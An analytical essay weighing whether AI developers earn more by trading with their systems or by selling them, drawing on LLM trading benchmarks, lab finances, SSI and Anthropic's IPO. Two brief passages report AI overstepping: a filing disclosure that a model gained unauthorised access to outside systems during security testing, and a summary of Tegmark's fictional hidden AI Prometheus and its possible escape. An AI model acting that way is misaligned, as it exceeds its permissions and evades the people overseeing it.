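Zhu and colleagues then worked out where the returns came from. For each day, they estimated how much shares in general had earned and how much extra had gone to shares with particular traits, such as high volatility or a recent rise in price, which investors call styles. Whatever a portfolio earned beyond its market and style returns came from choosing individual shares well or badly. The table shows five of the ten models. Its totals differ from the returns above because they add up daily returns, in percentage points, without compounding.

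| Model | Total | Stock picking | Market | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.3 | −0.7 | 41.8 | 29.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8 | 0.2 | 35.0 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.9 | −14.9 | 40.0 | 11.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4 | −38.5 | 38.3 | 23.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | 32.1 | 22.0 |

This is why the investment strategist Joachim Klement reads the high returns as a failure. He points out in *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.7's stock picking added only 0.2%, and that every other model's stock picking reduced its return. An investor can get the market return, and often a style return as well, from an index fund without paying for an AI to choose shares.

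Qwen3.6-Plus's choice of style is weak evidence of skill, because all ten models gained between 11 and 29 points from style, including the ones that lost money overall. They all favored volatile shares that had recently moved a lot, and that style made money in this period. A single period can't show whether they would have changed their style in time if it had stopped making money.

Zhu and colleagues also trained 18 models on earlier Chinese price data and reported eight of them in their main comparison. Six of the eight beat the index in the same test. The best gained 86.6%, about the same as Qwen3.6-Plus, but its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen3.6-Plus. The trained models also leaned towards particular investment styles, so their returns don't prove that they could pick shares. Still, a similar return with a much smaller fall suggests that training on prices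 was the better method for this task. The task also suited the trained models, since the language models had no news or company reports to read.

*NextFund* (2026) ranked some of the same models very differently. In this live test, eight models traded seven large Chinese shares, which were identified by their real names. GLM-5.1 had the highest return in the first quarter of 2026, 9.8%, and Kimi-K2.6 had the best return for the risk it took. These two had finished last in Zhu and colleagues' test. The trials provided different data and tools, but luck alone could reverse a ranking based on seven shares and one quarter.

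### Smaller models from 2026

Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Wang gave his models news. He had six small and medium-sized models trade 56 large US shares in three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market from 2 January to 11 November 2026. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5. They made trading decisions once a week and paid realistic trading costs. In most runs, they saw codes instead of the shares' names.

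In 2026, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index gained 12.1%, while no model averaged more than 8.1%. In 2022, the fund lost 18.6% and every model did better. Both results came from the models keeping about half their money in cash. The models also timed their trades badly. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in shares at the February peak, 14% at the March low and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

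None of the 91 runs showed a statistically significant edge. A single run can't rule one out, because its estimated edge had a typical margin of error of about 7 percentage points a year. With that much uncertainty, the two-point edge that the ten-person firm hopes for would take about 50 years to confirm. Averaging all the runs gives a more precise estimate of −2.3% a year, with a likely range from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these models probably did not have the firm's hoped-for edge.

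Wang also compared each trade with the same trade in a random share from the same industry on the same day. The models did about as well as the random choices. Reading the news didn't help them either. Two of them, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, earned just as much when he removed the headlines or replaced them with headlines about a different company. All the models that traded actively tended to buy shares with good news, but the price had usually adjusted by the time they could buy.

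Larger models, or models with data that other traders don't have, might do better. Wang used public headlines and a plain prompt that suggested no trading method. This is a fair test of asking a model what to buy, but a weaker test of what a skilled firm could build around the same model.

### Signs of a small edge

Some studies do find useful information in language models' output. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity from April 2025 to January 2026, using portfolios that bought the shares each model ranked highest and bet against those it ranked lowest. Simple questions, such as which shares to buy, were useless. With a detailed, structured prompt, Gemini and Perplexity produced statistically significant excess returns. After a further round of step-by-step reasoning, all four models did, with an average t-statistic of 2.45.

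Those returns are almost too good to be true. A t-statistic of 2.45 over ten months requires a yearly information ratio of about 2.7, far above what the best tenth of professional managers achieve. The study also included several combinations of model and prompt, which raises the chance that some succeeded by luck. The results would be much more convincing if they were repeated over the following year with the same prompts.

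Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, avoided contamination by using models as fixed summaries of text published before their training ended. They found that the models extracted information associated with later profits and share returns, beyond what standard valuation measures captured. If so, investors had not fully used public information, but the association with returns does not show that trading on it would have made a profit.

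Trading costs determine whether one of Wang's own results could be traded at a profit. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of the tone of each headline had a correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns. That makes them about as predictive as the program that is right 51% of the time, and part of the correlation may come from memory, since the data for two of the three markets predate the model's training cutoff. Trading on the ratings would have meant replacing 82% of the highest-rated shares every day, and a cost of 0.027% on each purchase and sale would have erased the gain.

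XTX earns roughly 0.004% of what it trades, so its costs must be far lower than that. A language model's ratings could therefore be valuable to XTX but not to the ten-person firm, even if both rent the same model.

Wang looked at ten heavily covered US shares in 2026 and found that they moved an average of 0.4% in the direction of earnings news within about an hour. The remaining movement was too uncertain to count as a profit. A slow AI that needed an hour to read a company's results would miss the first movement. A fast one might not catch it either, because a smaller sample of minute-by-minute prices showed no reliable gain from trading within minutes.

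### Good forecasts and market prices

Prediction markets seem to suit language models better than share markets do, because they reward judgement about events. On Polymarket, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 60%. Yu and colleagues also ran their 21 models on Polymarket with imaginary money, and 17 of them lost money. GPT-4.1, which had been the best at trading shares, lost 34%, and models with higher LMArena scores tended to do worse.

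The models often reacted to news that was already in the price. On 13 October 2025, most of them switched from betting against a Russia-Ukraine ceasefire that year to betting on one, and made no profit from the switch.

AI systems can be good forecasters. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in a Metaculus forecasting tournament, ahead of most of the people who entered. Newer systems may well be better. But tournaments reward accuracy, whereas a trader profits only when its forecast differs from the market price and is more accurate. If an AI estimates that an event has a 60% chance of happening, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 60 cents, the AI has no reason to trade, even if its forecast is good.

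Suppose the market price is typically wrong by 4 percentage points and an AI's forecast by 6, and that their errors are unrelated. If the AI forecasts 60% and the contract costs 50 cents, the best estimate combining the two is only about 53%, because the price is more reliable. The contract is therefore worth about 3 cents more than it costs. An AI that relies only on its own forecast will put the difference at 10 cents and bet far too much.

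So even a forecaster less accurate than the market can make money, as long as it makes different mistakes. A language model that reads the same articles as everyone else probably makes many of the same ones. In this example, if the correlation between the two sets of errors is two-thirds, the AI's forecast adds no information beyond the price, and the 3-cent advantage disappears. Trading fees would exceed the shrinking advantage well before the correlation got that high.

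A firm that plans to buy a general forecaster and trade on its predictions would do better with one that is slightly less accurate on average but uses information other traders have ignored.

### Language models alongside people

Most professional investors would choose the strategy themselves and have a model read documents, check figures or carry out rules. Trials that give a model control of all the money don't test this use. Wang's models carried out rules reliably. When he told GPT-5.6 Luna to hold at least 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, it reduced its investment in shares in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points.

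The best-known evidence on such combinations comes from *Generative AI and Asset Management*, in which Jinfei Sheng and colleagues compared hedge funds that adopted generative AI after ChatGPT's release in 2022 with funds that did not. The adopters' risk-adjusted returns improved by two to four percentage points a year relative to the others. Sheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the funds' AI specialists and partly to ChatGPT's strength in analysing information about individual companies.

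The ten-person firm wants this same edge of two points a year, and these funds were trading real money. The comparison does not prove that AI caused the whole improvement, because funds that adopted it early may also have been improving their data and hiring better analysts. They also had human managers who could ignore a bad suggestion. Part of the advantage may disappear as more funds adopt the tools, since the comparison was with funds that had not.

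## Trading with the system or selling it

Hedge funds that adopted ChatGPT were using a model that OpenAI could have kept for itself. OpenAI could have tried to trade on the model's answers, but it chose to sell them. The ten-person firm made the opposite choice with its price forecaster. Either owner could have compared the options with a rough calculation:

yearly profit from trading = edge × usable capital − costs

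yearly profit from selling = users × (price − cost of serving each user) − other costs

The firm expects an extra 2% on $50 million, or $1 million a year. Suppose its program translated contracts instead, and each customer paid $100 a month and cost $40 a month to serve. The firm would keep $720 a year per customer, so it would need about 1,400 customers to match its trading profit, and additional customers to cover the cost of a sales team.

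The choice also depends on how long each profit lasts. Selling the system helps imitators, who can study what it does and even train their own models on its answers. Suppose selling earns $2 million in the first year, but imitators halve the profit every year after that, so the total never exceeds $4 million. If secret trading earns $1 million a year for five years, it brings in more, a total of $5 million.

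### Which systems suit which choice

A product only has to be better or cheaper than whatever its customers would otherwise use, while a trading program has to beat the market. A system that writes reports as well as an average analyst for a tenth of the cost could be useful in thousands of offices but may have no trading edge, because prices probably already reflect what better analysts know.

A firm whose program only forecasts prices usually earns more by trading with it than by selling it, because customers' orders would use up the same mispricing. If $50 million is the most profitable amount to invest in the firm's strategy, a customer who invests another $50 million reduces the total profit. The two together can't earn more than the firm could alone unless the customer can trade more cheaply, and the customer won't pay more than it expects to gain.

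That exception could matter if the firm's forecasts were too weak to cover its own trading costs, because it could still sell them to XTX, whose costs are far lower. Selling also makes sense for an owner who has a good forecaster but too little money to trade with.

A general system, by contrast, doesn't become less valuable to one customer when others use it. An office that uses it to translate contracts benefits just as much if the office next door does the same. The owner can therefore keep adding customers until it runs out of buyers or computers.

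An owner can both trade with a system and sell it if customers mostly use it for something other than trading. Liang Wenfeng has a separate organisation for each, with High-Flyer trading and DeepSeek developing language models. But the two uses compete for chips. XTX's British companies earned about $90,000 after tax in 2025 for each of the group's 25,000 AI chips. Another 25,000 chips would have earned much less, because each increase in model size improves XTX's forecasts by less than the one before. A seller with customers waiting can earn about as much from each additional chip as from the previous one.

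### Mollick's secret trader

In the March 2026 post that gentic.news quotes, Ethan Mollick wrote that the financial markets would "almost by definition" be the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI. He added that this "Beats charging for API access", meaning charging customers to use the model through their own software. He therefore expected the first lab with such a system to keep quiet about it for as long as it could.

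A machine that reasons better than every trader should be able to find errors in their prices. It doesn't need customers to profit from those errors, so a good trade can pay out within days. Nikulina reports in *Financial markets offer fastest profits for superhuman AI, Ethan Mollick notes* that Mollick has said venture capital investments in AI take five to eight years to pay out.

However, the definition guarantees only an edge, not any particular amount of profit. The laboratory would have limited capital at first, and later its own orders would move prices against it. All trading firms together take in roughly $200 billion a year. This isn't a strict limit, because a superhuman AI might find profits that no firm earns today. But if it could also do most people's jobs, employers would have reason to pay far more than that for its work.

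Trading may therefore be the fastest way to earn money from a superhuman AI, while selling it may earn more in the end. A laboratory that wanted to do both would trade first, because once it sold the AI, its customers could use it to trade against the laboratory.

Mollick's claim is much weaker for a moderately capable system, which may do many kinds of office work well and still predict share prices less accurately than XTX's programs. The language models in Wang's tests could follow the news and carry out instructions, but they showed no trading edge. An exceptional narrow forecaster is a better candidate for quiet trading than a fairly good general model.

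This also makes the claim less likely for a laboratory that reaches superhuman AI gradually. Selling will probably have paid better than trading for years by then, so the laboratory will have customers who expect new models and investors who expect to see accounts. If it stopped releasing models, people would ask why. A laboratory that made one large leap, or had never sold anything, could keep quiet more easily.

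### The Omega Team's choice

In Max Tegmark's 2017 story, the Omega Team also has a machine far ahead of everyone else's and wants to keep it secret, but decides against trading. According to Nautilus, the machine, Prometheus, is at first extraordinary at programming AI systems and poor at many other things. The team starts with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks such as transcribing recordings.

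Prometheus can do about half the kinds of task acceptably. It writes a narrow program for each kind, and the team runs copies on computers rented from Amazon. Every dollar spent on rent earns more than $2. Customers typically pay after about eight hours and the team reinvests the money, so its funds double three times a day.

A stake of about $5,000 on Friday night would double six times by Sunday night, reaching about $330,000, which is enough to earn $1 million a day. If the doubling continued for another week, the team would have about $700 billion. In the story, income levels off at about $1 million a day because the team is running out of tasks and can't earn more without attracting attention.

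The team first considers investing this money in the stock market, but new rules on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) have limited its options. It also expects to earn far more from products than from trading, even though it could easily beat other investors. It estimates that $1 million of computing could produce a game that brings in $250 million in a week. At Medallion's average return of 66%, the same $1 million would earn $660,000 in a year.

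Tegmark's comparison is reasonable for a team with little money, because a game's income depends on how many people play it rather than on capital, which limits a trader's profit. The team still gives up on games, because a program running on players' computers might let Prometheus escape, and sells animated films and series instead. These bring in $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three months.

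The demand in this story depends on nobody else having similar technology. If other companies could rent programs that transcribed recordings just as well, the website's customers would use those instead of paying human rates. The gap between $1 of computing and $2 of income would soon close. The film company would also face competitors with very low production costs, so it could not charge as much for each episode, though its audience might still be huge.

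Tegmark takes detection more seriously. The team works under thousands of false names on the task website. If it has 5,000 accounts, each has to earn $200 a day. The film company then needs shell companies, invented suppliers in distant cities and real screenwriters who know nothing about Prometheus. Even so, its success leads people to speculate that someone has built a powerful AI.

Trading would have required fewer lies, although brokers and tax authorities can still see large profits. So Mollick's laboratory has a better plan for secrecy than Tegmark's team, but a worse one for income.

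### What AI developers and trading firms earn

Real AI developers now take in more each day than the Omega Team's film company did after three months. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion from July to September 2026, or about $184 million a day. A year earlier, it took in about $15 million a day. OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter comes to about $109 million a day.

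Both companies reached this level by selling openly, and their costs are nothing like the Omega Team's. Anthropic's operating expenses in the quarter were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on expensive computing power bought at short notice. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, it had an operating profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue.

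OpenAI is much further from making a profit than Anthropic. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud companies that rent out its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

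Some published losses are much larger because they include changes in the value of financial contracts. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of this was an accounting adjustment for notes that convert into shares. Anthropic had financed itself partly with these notes, which became more valuable as the company did. Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026) quotes a report that puts the company's operating loss for the first half of the year at only $693 million.

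OpenAI's 2025 results have caused similar confusion. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*, first reported a loss of about $38.5 billion, while TechSpot (2026) reported a loss of $21 billion in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI财务数据*, explains that the operating loss was $20.9 billion, and that charges related to OpenAI's change into a for-profit company increased the net loss to $38.5 billion. The operating loss is the better guide here because it shows whether selling AI covers the cost of developing and running it.

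The largest trading firms have comparable revenues. IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (2026) reports that Jane Street made more than $40 billion in the first seven months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Eastmoney's *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元* (2026) reports that Hudson River Trading, another computer-driven firm, had a record $11.4 billion in trading revenue from April to June.

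| Company | Period | Revenue | Profit or loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion, operating | 杨 |
| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion, adjusted operating | Dina |
| Anthropic | January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | about −$1.3 billion, operating | Associated Press, Tsai, Nolan |
| Jane Street | January to July 2026 | over $40 billion | | IBTimes UK |
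| Hudson River Trading | April to June 2026 | $11.4 billion | | Eastmoney |
| XTX Markets (British companies) | 2025 | about $5.3 billion | $2.3 billion after tax | Chmiel |

Jane Street's revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month, almost the same as Anthropic's in its latest quarter. But a dollar of trading revenue usually leaves more profit because losing trades have already been subtracted. XTX kept about 43% of its reported British revenue after tax. If Jane Street kept a third of its revenue, it made over $13 billion in seven months, while OpenAI and Anthropic both had operating losses.

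Trading looks better on current profit. But to earn what Jane Street earns, an AI developer would need Jane Street's data, connections and experience, and no developer has shown that its models can replace these. Even a perfect copy of the Medallion fund would bring in only as much in a year, before fees, as Anthropic's sales do in about five weeks, though far more of the trading money would be profit.

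There is no sign that either company is following Mollick's plan. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue came from charging customers for the tokens they used (the small pieces of text and other data that its models process), and a smaller part from subscriptions. A large trading business would be hard to reconcile with those figures, but a small experiment could go unnoticed.

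### Why developers sell

The most obvious reason to sell a general model rather than keep it for trading is that it has many other uses. The developer doesn't have to know in advance which use will be the most valuable, because customers find out for themselves. OpenAI says more than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to 杨. If it kept its models for trading, it would lose the income from their other uses in return for an edge that tests have not found.

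Competition reduces the income from selling the system, but so far much less than it would reduce a trading profit. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because use increased. But when five trading firms act on the same forecast, they can turn the whole profit into a loss.

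Serving all those customers is expensive. OpenAI paid Microsoft about $6 billion in 2025 towards the cost of providing its services, or 46 cents for every dollar of revenue. It spent another $19.2 billion on research and development, by 杨's figures. Even without that spending, it would have had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion. So OpenAI's sales did not pay for its research in 2025, and the company needed investors to believe that they would later.

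This need for capital is another reason to sell. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with $70 billion due within 12 months. Rapidly growing sales give investors a reason to provide such sums. In 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, three times what Jane Street made in the first seven months of the year, at a valuation of $852 billion.

Product income is also steadier than trading income. Jane Street lost $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month since 2016. It could absorb the loss because it had made more than $55 billion in the previous six months. A developer that relied on trading to pay for data centres might have to miss a payment or sell investments at a bad time after a large loss. Customers can leave, but they rarely take back money they have already paid.

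Users give developers information as well as money. A programmer who asks a model for code usually learns within minutes whether it works, and may tell the developer or ask again. Millions of such attempts show which tasks the model does badly. A trading account gives much poorer feedback, since the ten-person firm would need about 16 years to rule out luck as the explanation for its results.

A company that sells AI also has legal and commercial reasons not to trade. Its customers may send it unpublished results or a draft merger agreement, and trading on such information could be a crime. Even if the company kept this information from its trading desk, customers might not believe it. Banks and hedge funds in particular would be paying a competitor and showing it their questions.

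Anthropic's computing orders are large enough to affect its suppliers' share prices, so advance knowledge of them could be profitable even without AI forecasts. Trading on that knowledge would risk an investigation and the loss of the suppliers' trust.

These obstacles may not stop a developer, since companies evidently accept some conflicts of interest when they need each other. A commentator in The Register, whom Tsai quotes, notes that Anthropic depends for much of its computing power on customers who are also its competitors. But the developer would take on these risks for an uncertain profit, and DeepMind's project shows that a parent company may refuse. Most of these objections don't apply to the ten-person firm, because it has no customers.

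### Trading on beliefs about AI

Investors can also make money from AI by predicting how it will affect other companies, and they may not need an AI to make any of the trades. Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, is the best-known example.

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, launched the fund in 2024 alongside a long essay about the approach of general intelligence. Its director of research was Carl Shulman, who had discussed secret developers with Hanson in 2008. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, describes a simple strategy of buying shares in companies likely to benefit from AI, such as chip makers and power companies, and betting against industries that might fall behind. The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025.

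Aschenbrenner's fund relied on its managers' opinion about the future of technology, whereas a program like Medallion's can trade without one. The fund's success suggests that people who work on AI may notice its economic importance before other investors do. It is no evidence that narrow or slow AI can trade well, because the fund could have bought the same shares without a computer model.

In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released a powerful model and many investors sold AI-related shares. Graham Duncan, an adviser to the fund who had also invested in it, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and Shulman had already been following DeepSeek and thought the reaction excessive. They bought during the sell-off. If they had an edge, it came from human expertise, but a fund that mostly owns AI shares will do well in an AI boom even without special insight.

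Borrowing made the fund's results even harder to interpret. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026), AI-related shares fell suddenly in July 2026 and the fund's banks demanded more money as security for its loans. The fund came close to collapse and sold many of its shares to the hedge fund Citadel. It lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September.

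Those two figures imply that $100 invested in January had grown to about $539 by the end of June and then fallen to $188.50. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June had $35 left three months later. Returns therefore depended heavily on when an investor joined, and with gains and losses that large, one good year is weak evidence of skill.

The forced sale resembles the danger Shleifer and Vishny described. Risk.net's *Hedge fund of the year* (2026) reports that Citadel later closed the positions at a profit, so part of the gain from Aschenbrenner's beliefs about AI went to a firm that had the money to wait. After July, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund would take more care to avoid catastrophic losses. By November he was considering trading with borrowed money again, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026).

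## How early profit changes the need to show what a system can do

Aschenbrenner launched his fund alongside a long public essay about what he expected AI to do. The ten-person firm wants to fund itself without publishing anything. According to premise 4, it can do this either by using its trading profits or by showing investors a private record of them.

### Why inventors usually have to demonstrate

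In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they know it, and once they know it they no longer need to pay for it. If the ten-person firm explained its forecasting method to a bank, the bank could decline the offer and use the method anyway. A patent would not help much, because it would publish the method and the firm could rarely prove that a rival was using it in private.

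Inventors can show what an invention does while hiding how it works. A customer can judge a chatbot's answers without seeing its code. But rivals who see a public demonstration also learn what is possible, which may be all they need to start looking for the method.

Another problem for investors is that the owners know more than they do about what the firm is worth. Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf worked out the consequences in 1984. Suppose investors think the ten-person firm's program has an even chance of working, and that the firm is worth $100 million if it does and $20 million if it doesn't. The owners know it works. They want to sell $20 million of new shares to buy computers that would add $25 million to the firm's value, a gain of $5 million.

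Investors expect the firm to be worth $85 million after the purchase (an average current value of $60 million, plus the $25 million the purchase adds), so they ask for 20/85 of the shares, or 23.5%. The owners know it would be worth $125 million. Their remaining 76.5% would be worth $95.6 million, less than the $100 million they have now, so they don't sell and the firm doesn't get its computers. Owners of a program that doesn't work would gladly sell at the same price. Investors therefore have good reason to treat an offer of new shares as bad news.

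If the firm already had a spare $20 million in trading profits, it could buy the computers and its owners would keep the whole $5 million gain. In this model, a convincing demonstration would do just as well, because investors who knew that the program worked would accept 16% of the shares for the $20 million, leaving the owners with $105 million.

### What a trading record proves

A private trading record can show investors that a method has made money without revealing how it works. An auditor can check the firm's returns against its broker's statements without seeing the program's code. The record is also harder to stage than most demonstrations, because the firm can't control how prices move, whereas a company can rehearse a product launch and choose tasks that its system does well.

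However, a firm can pick which results to show. If it opens eight accounts that trade at random, each with an even chance of beating the market in any year, at least one will probably beat it three years in a row. An audit of that account alone would find nothing wrong. Even if the ten-person firm showed all its results, it would need about 16 years of them to rule out luck.

Hidden risk is harder to detect than luck. Suppose another firm has no forecasting program and earns its extra $1 million a year by selling insurance against a market crash. Each year there is a 5% chance of a crash, which would cost the firm $30 million, so on average it loses $500,000 a year. But there is a 77% chance of no crash in the first five years. In that case, its audited record will look better than the ten-person firm's, because it will have earned exactly $1 million every year.

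Investors could uncover the insurance business by examining the firm's positions. But if the firm really can forecast, a competitor could work out its method from a list of its positions and when it took them. The firm can prove that it made money without revealing much, but it has to reveal more to prove that it did so safely, which is a milder version of Arrow's problem. An independent risk expert whom the investors trust would help by examining the positions in confidence and reporting only the conclusions.

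### Growing on reinvested profit

A firm that funds itself doesn't need to convince anyone, but it has to wait. Suppose it starts with $10 million, earns 30% a year after tax and wages, and reinvests everything. It reaches $1 billion when its money has grown a hundredfold:

years = ln 100 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 17.6

| Yearly growth | Years from $10 million to $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 10% | 48.3 |
| 20% | 25.3 |
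| 30% | 17.6 |
| 63%, as Medallion earned before fees | 9.4 |

These figures assume that the strategy works as well with $1 billion as with $10 million. If it can only handle $50 million, the firm reaches that amount in about six years and then stops compounding. At $15 million a year, it would need another 63 years to save the rest of the $1 billion.

Developers rarely disclose the cost of training a single leading model, so their total spending has to serve as a guide. According to the investment research site Sacra, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter. At the third-quarter rate, $1 billion lasts a little over nine days. Much of this spending goes on serving customers, which a secret developer wouldn't have to do. But research alone is expensive. In a November 2025 interview with Ilya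 Sutskever, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments.

Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, replied that what matters is how a company uses the money, because his larger rivals divide their computing power among many projects. Earlier in the interview, he had argued that testing a new idea doesn't require the world's largest computer. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the current AI boom, needed only two graphics chips, and no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. He agreed that more computing power helps in building the best possible system.

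Trading profits could therefore pay for a discovery long before they could pay for a leading model. Growing at 30% a year, the firm has $100 million after about nine years, enough for a serious research group. DeepSeek's history fits this pattern: High-Flyer's money paid for its early research, and outside investors paid for its later growth. If the cost of a leading model also rises by 30% a year, the firm never gets any closer to affording one from trading profits alone.

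### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), raised its first $1 billion in about three months. He founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and promised that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) lists three funding rounds.

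| Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| July 2026 | $5 billion, reported | undisclosed |

The $5 billion reported for Nvidia's investment is less certain than the other amounts, because neither company gave a figure and Verdict attributes the number to Bloomberg. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts the total raised at more than $7 billion, slightly below the sum of the three rounds.

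SSI had no trading profits to show these investors and no revenue of any kind. By 25 November 2026 it had released no model, product or paper. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that it was concentrating on research and that the answer would "reveal itself". The Decoder, citing a Financial Times report, said that even investors had seen little of the research at the time of the 2025 round. While SSI was negotiating that round, The Information concluded that investors in such companies must be looking at more than projected revenue.

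SSI's investors were presumably judging Sutskever, who had helped create AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and led some of its most important research. His reputation served as a demonstration of his ability. Other people had mostly paid for the work behind it, and it didn't have to reveal anything about what he was working on now.

The 2026 round came with a private demonstration. Nvidia (2026) said that it entered the partnership after getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research. This resembles Shulman's 2008 suggestion that secret developers could prove their success to a few rich backers. SSI said that its research was now worth scaling and that the money would let it multiply its computing power by ten within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

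It is hard to judge how much the research persuaded Nvidia to invest in SSI, because Nvidia also sells the chips. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that SSI will probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. Such a supplier can take more risk on unproven research than an ordinary investor can.

SSI counts against premise 4 in one respect. It has stayed secretive for more than two years without earning anything, so a developer doesn't need early profit to avoid public demonstration. But very few people have Sutskever's record. Ten unknown programmers who claimed to have a new route to general intelligence would not raise $1 billion in three months, and a trading record could help them a lot. Even Liang Wenfeng, who had already built a successful fund, found venture capitalists reluctant to back DeepSeek on terms he liked.

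Reputation may not let a lab stay silent forever either. Globes reported in August 2026 that some of SSI's backers were thought to be pressing for progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker of the Atreides fund, had said that SSI would launch its first model within days, but no launch followed. FutureSearch now gives a 40% chance that SSI will have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

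### Hiring, customers and rivals

A secretive firm still has to recruit researchers, who must join without knowing much about what it has achieved and who find it harder to build a reputation outside the firm if they can't publish. High pay can make up for some of this, as it does at trading firms, and SSI needs only about 50 people. A laboratory that needs thousands would find it much harder to recruit them without saying what they will work on.

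Customers put more pressure on a developer to show what its system can do, because they compare its product with everyone else's. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) connects the slowdown with a period when the company's models had fallen behind in practical quality. A company in that position can't reserve its best model for private trading for long without losing customers. The ten-person firm can ignore a rival's new chatbot, unless the announcement draws away its engineers or shows competitors how to make better forecasts.

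Sutskever has also come to see a reason for showing AI that is unrelated to raising money. He told Patel that even most people who work on AI can't imagine how powerful it will become, and that essays don't help much. "You've got to be showing the thing," he said. He added that this change of mind might affect SSI's plans.

### Selling shares to the public

Public markets can supply far more money than the other two routes, but companies must disclose far more information to use them. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company needs before selling shares to the American public. A company can keep the draft private until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic published its registration statement, called an S-1, on 26 October.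 In November it raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is about ten times what SSI has raised in total.

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion of it. But its computing commitments were several times larger, so even with that much cash it had a reason to disclose its finances.

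Anthropic had to reveal a good deal in return. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing runs to more than 300 pages, about 94 of them on risks. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue. Nearly half of its revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it. Anthropic also disclosed that its model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing, and estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules.

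Anthropic revealed much more about its finances than about its methods. A competitor could learn from these disclosures which customers to approach, but not how to build a better model. The most useful disclosure about capability may be Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as using AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also thinks the company played down the dangers.

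A firm that makes its money from secret trading would dislike almost every part of this process. It would have to publish its trading revenue and explain what could make that revenue disappear, then do both again every quarter. Confidential drafts don't fully protect it either, since Nolan notes that parts of Anthropic's finances leaked before the public filing. The firm could instead sell shares in a separate company, as an owner of both a trading business and an AI laboratory might, but it would then have to disclose any important dealings between the two.

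### What outsiders could see of a hidden system

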